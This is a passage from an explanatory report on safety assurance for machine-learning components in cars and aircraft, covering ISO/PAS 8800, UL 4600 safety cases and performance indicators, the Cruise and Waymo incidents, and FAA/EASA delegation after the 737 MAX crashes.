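The developers next translate these three requirements into a measure they can use during training. Under the first machine learning requirement, MLR1, the detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines precision, the share of reported signs that are real, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

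A detector can reach 0.90 and still violate SR1. If it finds 90% of the signs without a false alarm and never finds the rest, the area under its curve is 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

The score also depends on how closely the detector's box around a sign matches the correct box. Developers measure this as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. This ratio is a poor indicator of distance error. For a camera with 50 pixels per degree, a sign 75 centimetres wide at 80 metres is about 27 pixels wide. If the detector's box is one pixel too narrow, the match is still 96%, but a distance calculated from the sign's apparent width is wrong by about 3 metres, which is more than the 1.2 metres SR3 allows.

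Hawkins requires a justification that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, including a calculation of distances from the images. The example does not include this calculation, so the choice of 0.90 is a judgement.

### The data and the tests

A second requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 figure to four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow from MLR1 and MLR2.

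| Data requirement | How the project met it | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of the car's camera | Used another camera with the same resolution and comparable performance | How similar the cameras must be |
| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Collected images in Germany and removed signs that the UK does not use | Whether German roads are similar enough to British ones |
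| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | How many labels to check |
| DR4: every UK sign has the same number of images | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs | Whether merging signs preserves the balance |
| DR5: images cover every viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic rain, fog and glare | Which combinations are viable, and whether synthetic rain resembles real rain |

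The solution for DR2 is the least convincing. It removes German signs without adding British ones, and because Germans drive on the right, most signs there stand on the opposite side of the road from those in Britain.

DR5 is very demanding. The conditions form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The collected images contain 43 classes of sign, so covering every combination for every class would take at least 74,304 images, and the project had about 52,000. Many combinations are impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to decide which ones to exclude.

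The developers start from a network built for an autonomous truck and train many versions of it. They discard versions that fail to meet MLR1 or MLR2 on internal test data, then choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. This choice is another safety judgement, because driving into a junction after a missed sign and braking without cause after a false detection have different consequences.

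People outside the development team create the verification set. They include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The DeepCert tool then measures how much artificial haze the network tolerates. The chosen version keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

This result is meant to support the claim that the network detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. That claim also needs a conversion from haze to visibility in metres and a measurement of how well human drivers detect the signs, and the example has neither. If MLR2's "high" fog corresponds to more than 0.5, the detector has failed the requirement. The developers would then have to tell the vehicle engineers, who could restrict the car to lighter fog.

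Hawkins builds the assurance argument in five parts as the work proceeds. The main claim is that the detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it. Four claims support it: the machine learning requirements express those safety requirements correctly, the data are suitable, the developers chose the model properly, and independent tests confirm the result. Each claim points to a record such as the data analysis, the development log or the test report.

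Hawkins considers the finished argument compelling. It is well organised, and a reader can find the evidence for each claim. But the step from SR1 to MLR1 is not justified, so even perfect compliance with MLR1 would not show that the car misses no more signs than permitted. A real project would be expected to repeat the lifecycle, and should start by repairing this step.

### A battery estimator in a safety cage

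ISO/PAS 8800 is easier to apply when a simple physical check is available. Skoglund and colleagues applied it, along with ISO 26262, to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat or release gas into the passenger compartment.

A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate from the network. Skoglund and colleagues call this arrangement a safety cage and propose it as the boundary between the two standards, so that engineers develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under PAS 8800. The network keeps some safety requirements of its own unless the monitor can handle every way the network might fail.

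The researchers then forced individual bits in the network's inputs to 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by faults in the current and temperature inputs. One voltage fault affected the estimate only below about 44% charge. Because of how computers store numbers, forcing this bit to 1 turns an input of 0.4 into 1.6 but leaves 0.8 unchanged. A test on a full battery would therefore have missed the fault.

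The experiment covered discharging but not charging, and left the monitor for later work. That work will have to include faults in the sensors that the monitor and the network share.

### How PAS 8800 differs from EASA's approach

EASA gives applicants a numbered list of objectives and asks for a means of compliance with each. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for so many applications of a fast-changing technology, so it asks each project to make its own argument. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since PAS 8800 also contains firm requirements, such as pass/fail criteria for component tests, and EASA leaves most numbers to the applicant. But an aviation applicant at DAL C who provides no generalisation bound has clearly not met LM-04, while a carmaker may be able to make a convincing argument without one.

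On statistics, EASA asks for a bound with a stated confidence, while ISO discusses how quantitative targets and qualitative arguments can support each other. The BSI example gives neither a confidence level nor the number of test images, although both affect how a score should be interpreted. If a network detects the sign in 96% of 500 independent frames, the true rate could easily be below 95%. With the same score on 2,000 frames, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%.

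An assessor using EASA's list can check each objective against its records. Under PAS 8800, the assessor also has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. To support this judgment, an annex introduces "assurance claim points", where developers justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A claim point at the step from SR1 to MLR1 would have exposed the gap in the BSI example. The disadvantage of relying on judgment is that competent assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

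### General principles and a planned standard

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard. This let ISO publish it sooner, but its guidance is general. ISO says PAS 8800 covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning and does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, although most perception systems use them.

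*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. It compares several standards, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, and concludes that even together they do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep networks.

ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. It has abandoned a plan to turn the document into a two-part specification and instead registered two parts of a full International Standard on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and a lifecycle for any AI technology. ISO intends later parts to add detail for specific methods such as machine learning, so the guidance that developers of deep networks most need will probably come last.

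### Dividing the vehicle's risk among its components

PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements for the AI system, which someone must first derive from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. More detail about networks would not solve this earlier problem. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 adequately explains how to derive these requirements for cars whose drivers are allowed to look away from the road. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first such system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

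They propose measuring each component's uncertainty and calculating the effect on the vehicle. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two sensors fail together, which has a probability of about

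(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² = 0.000011.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. It assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause such as heavy spray made another sensor miss in a tenth of the cases where the best sensor does, this alone would add 0.0001, nine times the calculated total.

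### When one network drives the car

This method needs separate components, and some new driving systems lack them. In a conventional design, one program detects signs and other road users, another predicts movements, and a third plans the car's path. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such systems are displacing the modular design as the industry's dominant strategy. One attraction, according to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), is that training the whole system for driving avoids errors that build up through separately trained modules.

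A requirement like SR1 then has no component to apply to. The network does not output stop sign detections, so nobody can count the frames in which it detected a sign. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that the lack of explicit intermediate checks makes reliability in critical situations hard to ensure, and that low interpretability complicates compliance with regulations.

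Developers can still treat the whole network as one AI system and require the car to stop at stop signs. Much of PAS 8800 then applies, including the data set lifecycle and monitoring in operation. But the evidence becomes much harder to gather, because each time the car approaches a sign it produces only one result, and engineers can no longer combine measurements of separate sensors as in the BMW example.

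One partial remedy is to train the network to also output the signs it detects. This makes SR1 testable again, but a good result means little unless the network's braking depends on that output.

Another approach is to limit what the network can do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for end-to-end driving systems consists mainly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical versions will need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the network while it drives. A conventional program can easily block violent steering, but without an accurate map it would have much more trouble catching a missed stop sign.

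Formal proof can cover part of the network's behaviour. *Testing Between the Test Cases* applies it to end-to-end steering in poor visibility. The paper's tool calculates the full range of steering commands the network could give at any visibility level within defined bounds, including levels nobody tested. If all of those commands are within a safe limit, the steering is safe for those inputs. Engineers still have to choose the limit and show that the mathematical model of fog resembles real fog.

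The missing component requirements matter less when a driver supervises the system. Werling and colleagues explain that a supervised lane-keeping system can limit the steering force and leave the driver to correct the remaining errors. An acceptable rate might then be one failure in 1,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 30 hours for each of 100 test cars, so developers can test an end-to-end version as a whole. If the driver may look away, the acceptable rate is far lower and testing the whole car becomes impractical, but an end-to-end system has no separate components to test instead.

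## UL 4600: the safety case and the indicators that test it in the field

An end-to-end driving system has few separate components to test, so much of the evidence about its safety must come from the whole car on the road. UL 4600 makes such evidence part of the safety case. The developer writes down why the vehicle is safe, chooses measurements that would show if parts of that argument were false, and continues those measurements after release.

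### What the standard requires and leaves out

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, such as driverless taxis, but not lane-keeping systems used with an attentive driver. UL developed it with Edge Case Research, a company co-founded by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman was the standard's main author, so he is well placed to explain it but is not a neutral judge of how well it works.

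The central requirement is a single safety case. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires it to contain "essentially the entirety" of the material needed. The case covers the driving software, the design process, testing, tools, data, maintenance and the people around the vehicle.

To help developers notice what they have left out, each numbered clause comes with a list of prompts. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) names five kinds:

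| Kind of prompt | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Addresses it in every safety case |
| Required | Addresses it unless it cannot apply to the product |
| Highly recommended | Addresses it or gives a reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Considers it, with no need to justify leaving it out |
| Pitfall | Checks that the argument avoids a known mistake |

A prompt list about pedestrians might remind a team to consider people in wheelchairs, in costumes or lying in the road. The lists run to hundreds of pages, but Koopman says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers only have to deal with the items that matter to their vehicle. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add their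 own items to the lists.

UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and gives no benchmark for testing prototypes on the road. The standard also requires no particular technology, so a developer may use cameras alone or add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

One company could therefore aim for the same death rate as human drivers and another for a tenth of it, and both could comply. Meeting UL 4600 shows that a robotaxi's developer has made a complete argument, but not how safe the car is. Assessors judge the argument, and they must be independent of the people who wrote it.

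### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. This invented fragment concerns pedestrians and a robotaxi that drives at up to 40 kilometres per hour:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians | C2 to C5 cover every way the car could injure one | Hazard analysis, checked against the prompt lists |
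| C2: The car detects pedestrians in time to stop | It needs 18 metres to stop and detects them at 30 | Braking tests, and detection results for each kind of weather, light and pedestrian |
| C3: Camera and lidar rarely miss the same pedestrian | They work on different physical principles | Joint misses counted in recorded drives |
| C4: The car keeps its distance from pedestrians | It breaches the buffer zone around them at most once per 10,000 km | Simulation and road tests |
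| C5: After a collision, the car moves only when this is safe | It knows where everyone near it is | Tests with dummies, including one under the car |

C1 is the hardest claim to support because it depends on the list being complete. If the team had never thought about what the car does after a collision, C5 would be missing, and even perfect evidence for the other claims would not reveal the gap.

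The clause on machine learning bears mainly on C2 and C3. Developers must argue that the type of model and the training method are adequate, that the training and test data are acceptable, that the model tolerates variation in its inputs, and that later changes to it will not undermine safety. As under PAS 8800, they can choose their own evidence, provided it supports the claim.

### What counts as a safety performance indicator

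UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect claims in the safety case that turn out to be false. The standard originally defined an SPI as a performance metric related to safety, a definition so general that teams could apply it to almost anything. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) therefore narrowed it. Under the narrower definition, an SPI must compare measured values of a metric with a threshold, and the result must support or falsify a claim in the safety case.

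Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians. Whether that is good enough depends on what the lidar detects, so the miss rate becomes an SPI only when the team ties it to C3 and decides that anything above 1% would falsify that claim. Koopman and Kane contrast this with how smoothly a car takes corners, a key performance indicator (KPI) that matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

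Leading indicators give warning before anyone is hurt, while lagging indicators count the harm itself. Both kinds exist at every level:

| Level | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Breaches of the buffer zone per 10,000 km | Collisions with pedestrians per million km |
| Component | Share of pedestrians the camera misses and the lidar finds | Collisions caused by a missed detection |
| Process | Share of training labels that an audit finds wrong | Injuries caused by a mistake in maintenance |

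The process row extends SPIs beyond their meaning in aviation. Koopman and Kane note that aviation uses them for the operational phase, whereas UL 4600 also applies them to design work.

An SPI also differs from the onboard monitors described earlier, which have to react within seconds to protect one vehicle. Many SPI violations become visible only when someone adds up data from the whole fleet.

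### Four breaches in 10,000 kilometres

Suppose C4 is true, and the car breaches the buffer zone once per 10,000 km on average. In its first 10,000 km it does so four times. If breaches occur independently, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of four or more is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 0.019,

or about 2%. The developers should conclude that C4 is probably false, though they cannot be certain. Two breaches would have been much weaker evidence, since a car that meets the claim has a 26% chance of at least two.

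The 2% figure applies only if the four breaches were independent, so that needs checking first. If they all happened at one bus stop on one afternoon, they may amount to a single event, though they would still be worth investigating.

A threshold of four also produces false alarms when the team keeps checking. A million kilometres contains 100 stretches of 10,000 km, so a car that meets the claim would raise about two false alarms over that distance. A safety case with 200 indicators, each checked monthly and with the same false-alarm rate, would raise about four a month. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms.

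Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect, and four is already a poor detector. Counting over a longer distance improves both:

| Distance | Breaches that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the claim is true | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is twice the claimed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 100,000 km | 18 | 1.4% | 70% |

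A test car driving 200 km a day would take 500 days to cover the longer distance, while a fleet of 100 such cars would take five. The indicators are therefore weak when the fleet is small, which is also when its developers know least about the car.

The limit of one breach per 10,000 km also needs a justification. It follows if the developers accept one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million km and one breach in 1,000 ends in a collision. But the ratio of 1 to 1,000 is an assumption. A new software version might breach the zone less often but at higher speed, so that the indicator improves while the danger grows.

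Counting is poorly suited to very rare harms. If a developer allows one event per 100 million km, a fleet that drives 5 million km will probably see none, whether the true rate is on target or five times too high. As in RAND's calculation for deaths, confirming the claim would take far more driving than a new fleet can do. Koopman and Kane point out that a single event could be the one the budget allowed, so the developers have to look at the history of the whole fleet. That is statistically sound, but investigating one event can also reveal a cause that will operate again in every car.

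### From an alarm to a corrected car

After the four breaches, the developers study the recordings. Suppose three of the breaches involved people stepping out from behind a parked bus, and the training data contain few people who are partly hidden. The developers can first limit the danger by making the cars slow down near bus stops. They then collect more images of partly hidden people, retrain the network and test it again.

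The new network needs new evidence that it breaches the zone less than once per 10,000 km. By the method in the earlier section on testing, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 km without a breach, or about 47,000 km with one. A month with fewer breaches is not enough, because if the car's true rate is two per 10,000 km, there is an 86% probability of fewer than four in the next 10,000 km even without a fix.

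Sometimes the cause of a breach is a fault in the safety argument rather than in the car. If the fourth breach was a pedestrian squeezing past a car that had already stopped, the team could reasonably redefine the indicator to count only breaches by moving cars. But a team could also redefine an indicator to hide an inconvenient result. Developers should therefore change an indicator only for a reason they would have accepted before the bad reading, and they should recalculate the earlier results under the new definition.

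EASA calls its version of this loop continuous safety assessment. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data the system must record for this assessment. Under SA-03, the applicant sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions hold. Under ORG-03, the organisation is responsible for a process that analyses operational data and in-service events.

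A metric and threshold under SA-03 are close to an SPI. SA-03 also adds an evaluation period, which is useful because the false-alarm rate depends on it. The main difference is that a violation under UL 4600 falsifies a named claim, and the structure of the safety case shows which other claims depended on it. A violation under SA-03 undermines a design assumption, and the applicant has to work out which objectives relied on it.

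Aircraft manufacturers are also at a practical disadvantage because airlines operate the aircraft. A manufacturer needs the airlines' cooperation to get data and install changes, whereas a robotaxi company usually controls its whole fleet.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

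| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking at once would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts pulling over to the side of the road |
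| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

The engineering consultancy Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car moved to clear the lane, as its designers intended after a side impact. The public reports describe events, not safety-case claims, so the failed claim has to be inferred, but it resembles C5. The designers assumed that pulling over after a collision reduces risk, which is true only if the car has correctly located the person it hit.

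Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged such a design. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe cars that stopped to avoid a crash and then got in the way of emergency crews. Moving out of traffic is therefore a legitimate safety aim, but here it conflicted with a more important one.

A count of injuries to pedestrians could not have given a warning. According to the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Three leading indicators might have done better:

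- Accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car went from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rules of the road, and it can happen on any ordinary day.
- Losing track of a pedestrian nearby. The car dropped her track two seconds before the impact and recovered it only intermittently.
- Misclassifying collisions in tests with a dummy on the ground. In its recall filing, quoted by NBC Bay Area, Cruise wrote that the fault could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground".

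Neither investigation covered Cruise's safety engineering, so they do not show whether the company measured any of these. Some signs were visible outside the company. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation later that month, citing two crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise quickly had the information it needed for a diagnosis. Remote assistants connected to the car while it was still dragging the pedestrian. But Cruise first recorded the crash as minor, and no engineer told the company's crisis channel about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the crash. The fleet kept driving even after that message. Koopman reports that the chief executive called the event an "extremely rare" edge case and judged it against the company's overall record.

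This argument relies on a budget of rare events, and it was a poor reason to carry on. If the budget allows one such injury per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing one within five million miles is about 5%, so the count was already suspicious. More importantly, every car in the fleet had the same collision software and would have responded to the same situation in the same way.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had failed to disclose. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), covering 950 units, followed on 2 November. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the corrected software went first to test cars with human supervisors, which was a sensible way to begin reassessing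 it.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis began stopping for buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. In some cases, the software then treated the car as blocking a bus and moved it out of the way.

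As at Cruise, a rule against obstructing traffic overrode a rule about staying still. The claim that a car remains stopped while a bus is loading failed. That claim depended on another, that the release did not make existing behaviour worse.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
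| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to issue a recall |

Waymo's indicator worked in that engineers traced its rising rate to the cause without a collision. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the update of the last car. Waymo could probably have had an earlier warning by replaying recorded bus encounters with the new release and counting how often the car moved while the stop arm was out. A suitable threshold would have been zero. The recall report does not mention such a test.

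How common the fault appears depends on whether citations are counted per mile or per stopped school bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus. If the cars met 6,000 stopped buses in that time, they received a citation at one in 500.

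Some of the best data came from outside Waymo. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, published by School Transportation News, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. These cameras can record encounters that may be missing from the cars' own data, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus may not log that it met one.

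They also showed that the correction was incomplete. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and Education Week (2026) quoted the district's spokesperson as saying the incidents had continued after the recall.

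At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes a car that stopped correctly on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software fix could not have prevented this. The failed claim was about the remote assistants, and an indicator for it would be the share of their answers that reviewers later find wrong.

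Five of the six vehicles that passed that bus were not Waymo's, which complicates the choice of threshold. Waymo considered human drivers' rates when it decided on the recall, and according to Axios it believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. A car could be better than human drivers and still break the law regularly. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company also cited 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human benchmarks. Even if that is right, a good overall injury rate cannot show that the cars wait for school buses.

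Waymo also had the option of narrowing the ODD while it worked on the software, which protects people before anyone has finished the diagnosis. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked it not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours, but the recall report lists only the software update as a remedy. Waymo did restrict its operating conditions in two later recalls. According to NHTSA notices, it tightened its weather limits in 2026 after cars drove into standing water, and it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones.

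On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). The lack of citations is good evidence that later changes worked if cameras and police kept recording as before, though schools were closed for part of the period. The first correction took eight weeks, but a year later the regulator had not established whether it was enough.

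### Can a safety case be written to persuade?

The developer writes the safety case, wants to sell the product, and has to conclude that it is safe. Critics of safety cases object that people in this position look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. A British inquiry found a similar problem after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The team behind the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

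UL 4600 contains several defences. The prompts and pitfalls make developers address topics they might prefer to avoid, and the assessors' job is to look for weaknesses. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that the standard forces a team to structure its argument so that the team can honestly support its main claim. Beuse sat on the panel behind the standard, so this is a supporter's view.

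Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are the strongest answer to the concern that a safety case can be persuasive but wrong, because field data can contradict its claims. Once a developer has written "at most one breach per 10,000 km", four breaches in that distance count against the claim, however well the case is argued. But the developer also chooses the metrics and thresholds, and can pick ones that are unlikely to reveal problems. At Cruise, a team that measured only injuries to pedestrians would have had nothing to report until the night of the crash. For each important claim, an assessor should therefore ask what observation would falsify it and whether the fleet is recording that observation.

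Indicators also cannot test a claim that nobody wrote down. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to a given operating environment, while real roads keep changing and nobody can define them completely. A partial remedy is to investigate every serious surprise, even if no indicator has crossed its threshold, and add the missing claim. This only works if the company treats the surprise as evidence against its safety case. Cruise's managers spent the first night mostly correcting news reports that blamed their car for the initial collision.

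## Who checks the evidence: regulators, delegates, manufacturers and independent assessors

On the night of the Cruise crash, only the company's own staff had the data that should have led to the fleet being stopped. Regulators and standards bodies have several ways of getting someone else to examine a developer's evidence. These methods differ mainly in who examines the evidence, when they do it, and who pays them.

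A hypothetical file illustrates the differences. It covers a camera network that detects people ahead of a vehicle, which could be a taxiing aircraft or a driverless car, and contains the data requirements, labelled images, training records and a test report. According to the report, the network missed nobody in 10,000 test images, which would show with 95% confidence that it misses people in fewer than 0.03% of images.

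The file also contains a mistake. The 10,000 images come from only 100 journeys, so they count as about 100 independent examples and show only that the miss rate is below 3%. Anyone can find this, but only by comparing the test report with the list of journeys.

| Arrangement | Who reads the file before use | What they may demand | If they disagree with the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Europe | The company's verification engineers, and EASA for the parts it selects | Any compliance data, and more tests | EASA withholds the certificate, and the company can appeal |
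| Aviation, United States | Company employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA for the parts it keeps | The same | The FAA decides |
| Cars, United States | Nobody outside the company has to | Once it investigates, NHTSA can order the company to hand over documents | NHTSA can order a recall, which the company can fight in court |
| Cars, Europe | A technical service and an approval authority | Audits, demonstrations and more tests | The authority refuses approval and the car cannot go on sale |
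| Independent assessment | An assessor whom the developer employs or hires | Whatever the standard or contract allows | The assessor withholds a favourable report, which stops a sale only if a law or customer requires one |

### Aviation: the company checks and the authority selects

A company that designs airliners in Europe needs a design organisation approval from EASA. To get it, the company must show that it employs competent people and checks its own designs reliably. A compliance verification engineer checks and signs each piece of evidence, and must not be its author. A separate group monitors whether this system of checks works. The company then declares that the design meets the rules.

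EASA reads only some of the evidence. Under point 21.B.100 of the EU's certification rules, it divides the evidence into groups and chooses its level of involvement in each, based on how likely the company is to have overlooked a failure to comply and how much harm that failure could do. It considers novelty, complexity, criticality and the company's record in the field.

A learned component is novel and few companies have a track record with one, so EASA would probably read the hypothetical test report itself. Under the same rule, it would read less after each successful project. This uses scarce staff efficiently, but a good record is weaker evidence for learned components than for conventional software, because each new data set can introduce a new mistake.

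Most disagreements end in a certification review item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle how to treat a novel or disputed point. EASA can bring its AI guidance into a project this way, although it warns in Issue 2 that the guidance does not guarantee approval.

The FAA goes further and delegates the compliance decision itself. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer's employees, called unit members, determine on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies. The manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA chooses which findings to make itself and can take back any it has delegated.

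Delegation saves money and time. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know the design better than an outside inspector does and can object early, when changes cost less. This argument is especially strong for machine learning, because most of the people who understand a model work for its developer. But this also means the FAA has fewer people who could notice a wrong finding.

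### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. MCAS contained no machine learning. Its code did what its requirements specified, but the safety assessment behind those requirements was mistaken.

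Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result and did not pass it on. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

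An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that separate groups of FAA staff had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, so the agency knew too little to judge Boeing's proposals independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans by late 2016.

The landing aid in the earlier comparison qualified for DAL C on a similar assumption, that pilots would notice wrong guidance in time. If the company's own employees judge both the network and this assumption, a mistake about the assumption can hide how much a mistake about the network matters.

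Congress reformed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve individual unit members, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work faces a fine. Manufacturers must disclose any airliner system that can change the flight path without a crew command. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate a finding on it until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour.

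This last rule is the most useful for learned components, but it has a weakness. A manufacturer can classify a failure as only major on the assumption that pilots will cope with it. On a narrow reading of the rule, the FAA then has no duty to review that assumption before delegating. The agency would have to question the classification first.

Later findings suggest that the pressure on delegates has eased but not ended. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. The FAA alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month, the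 FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, alternating weekly with the agency's own inspectors.

### American carmakers certify their own vehicles

In the United States, a driverless car can go on sale without any federal official having reviewed the safety evidence. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA checks afterwards by testing cars it has bought and investigating complaints and crashes.

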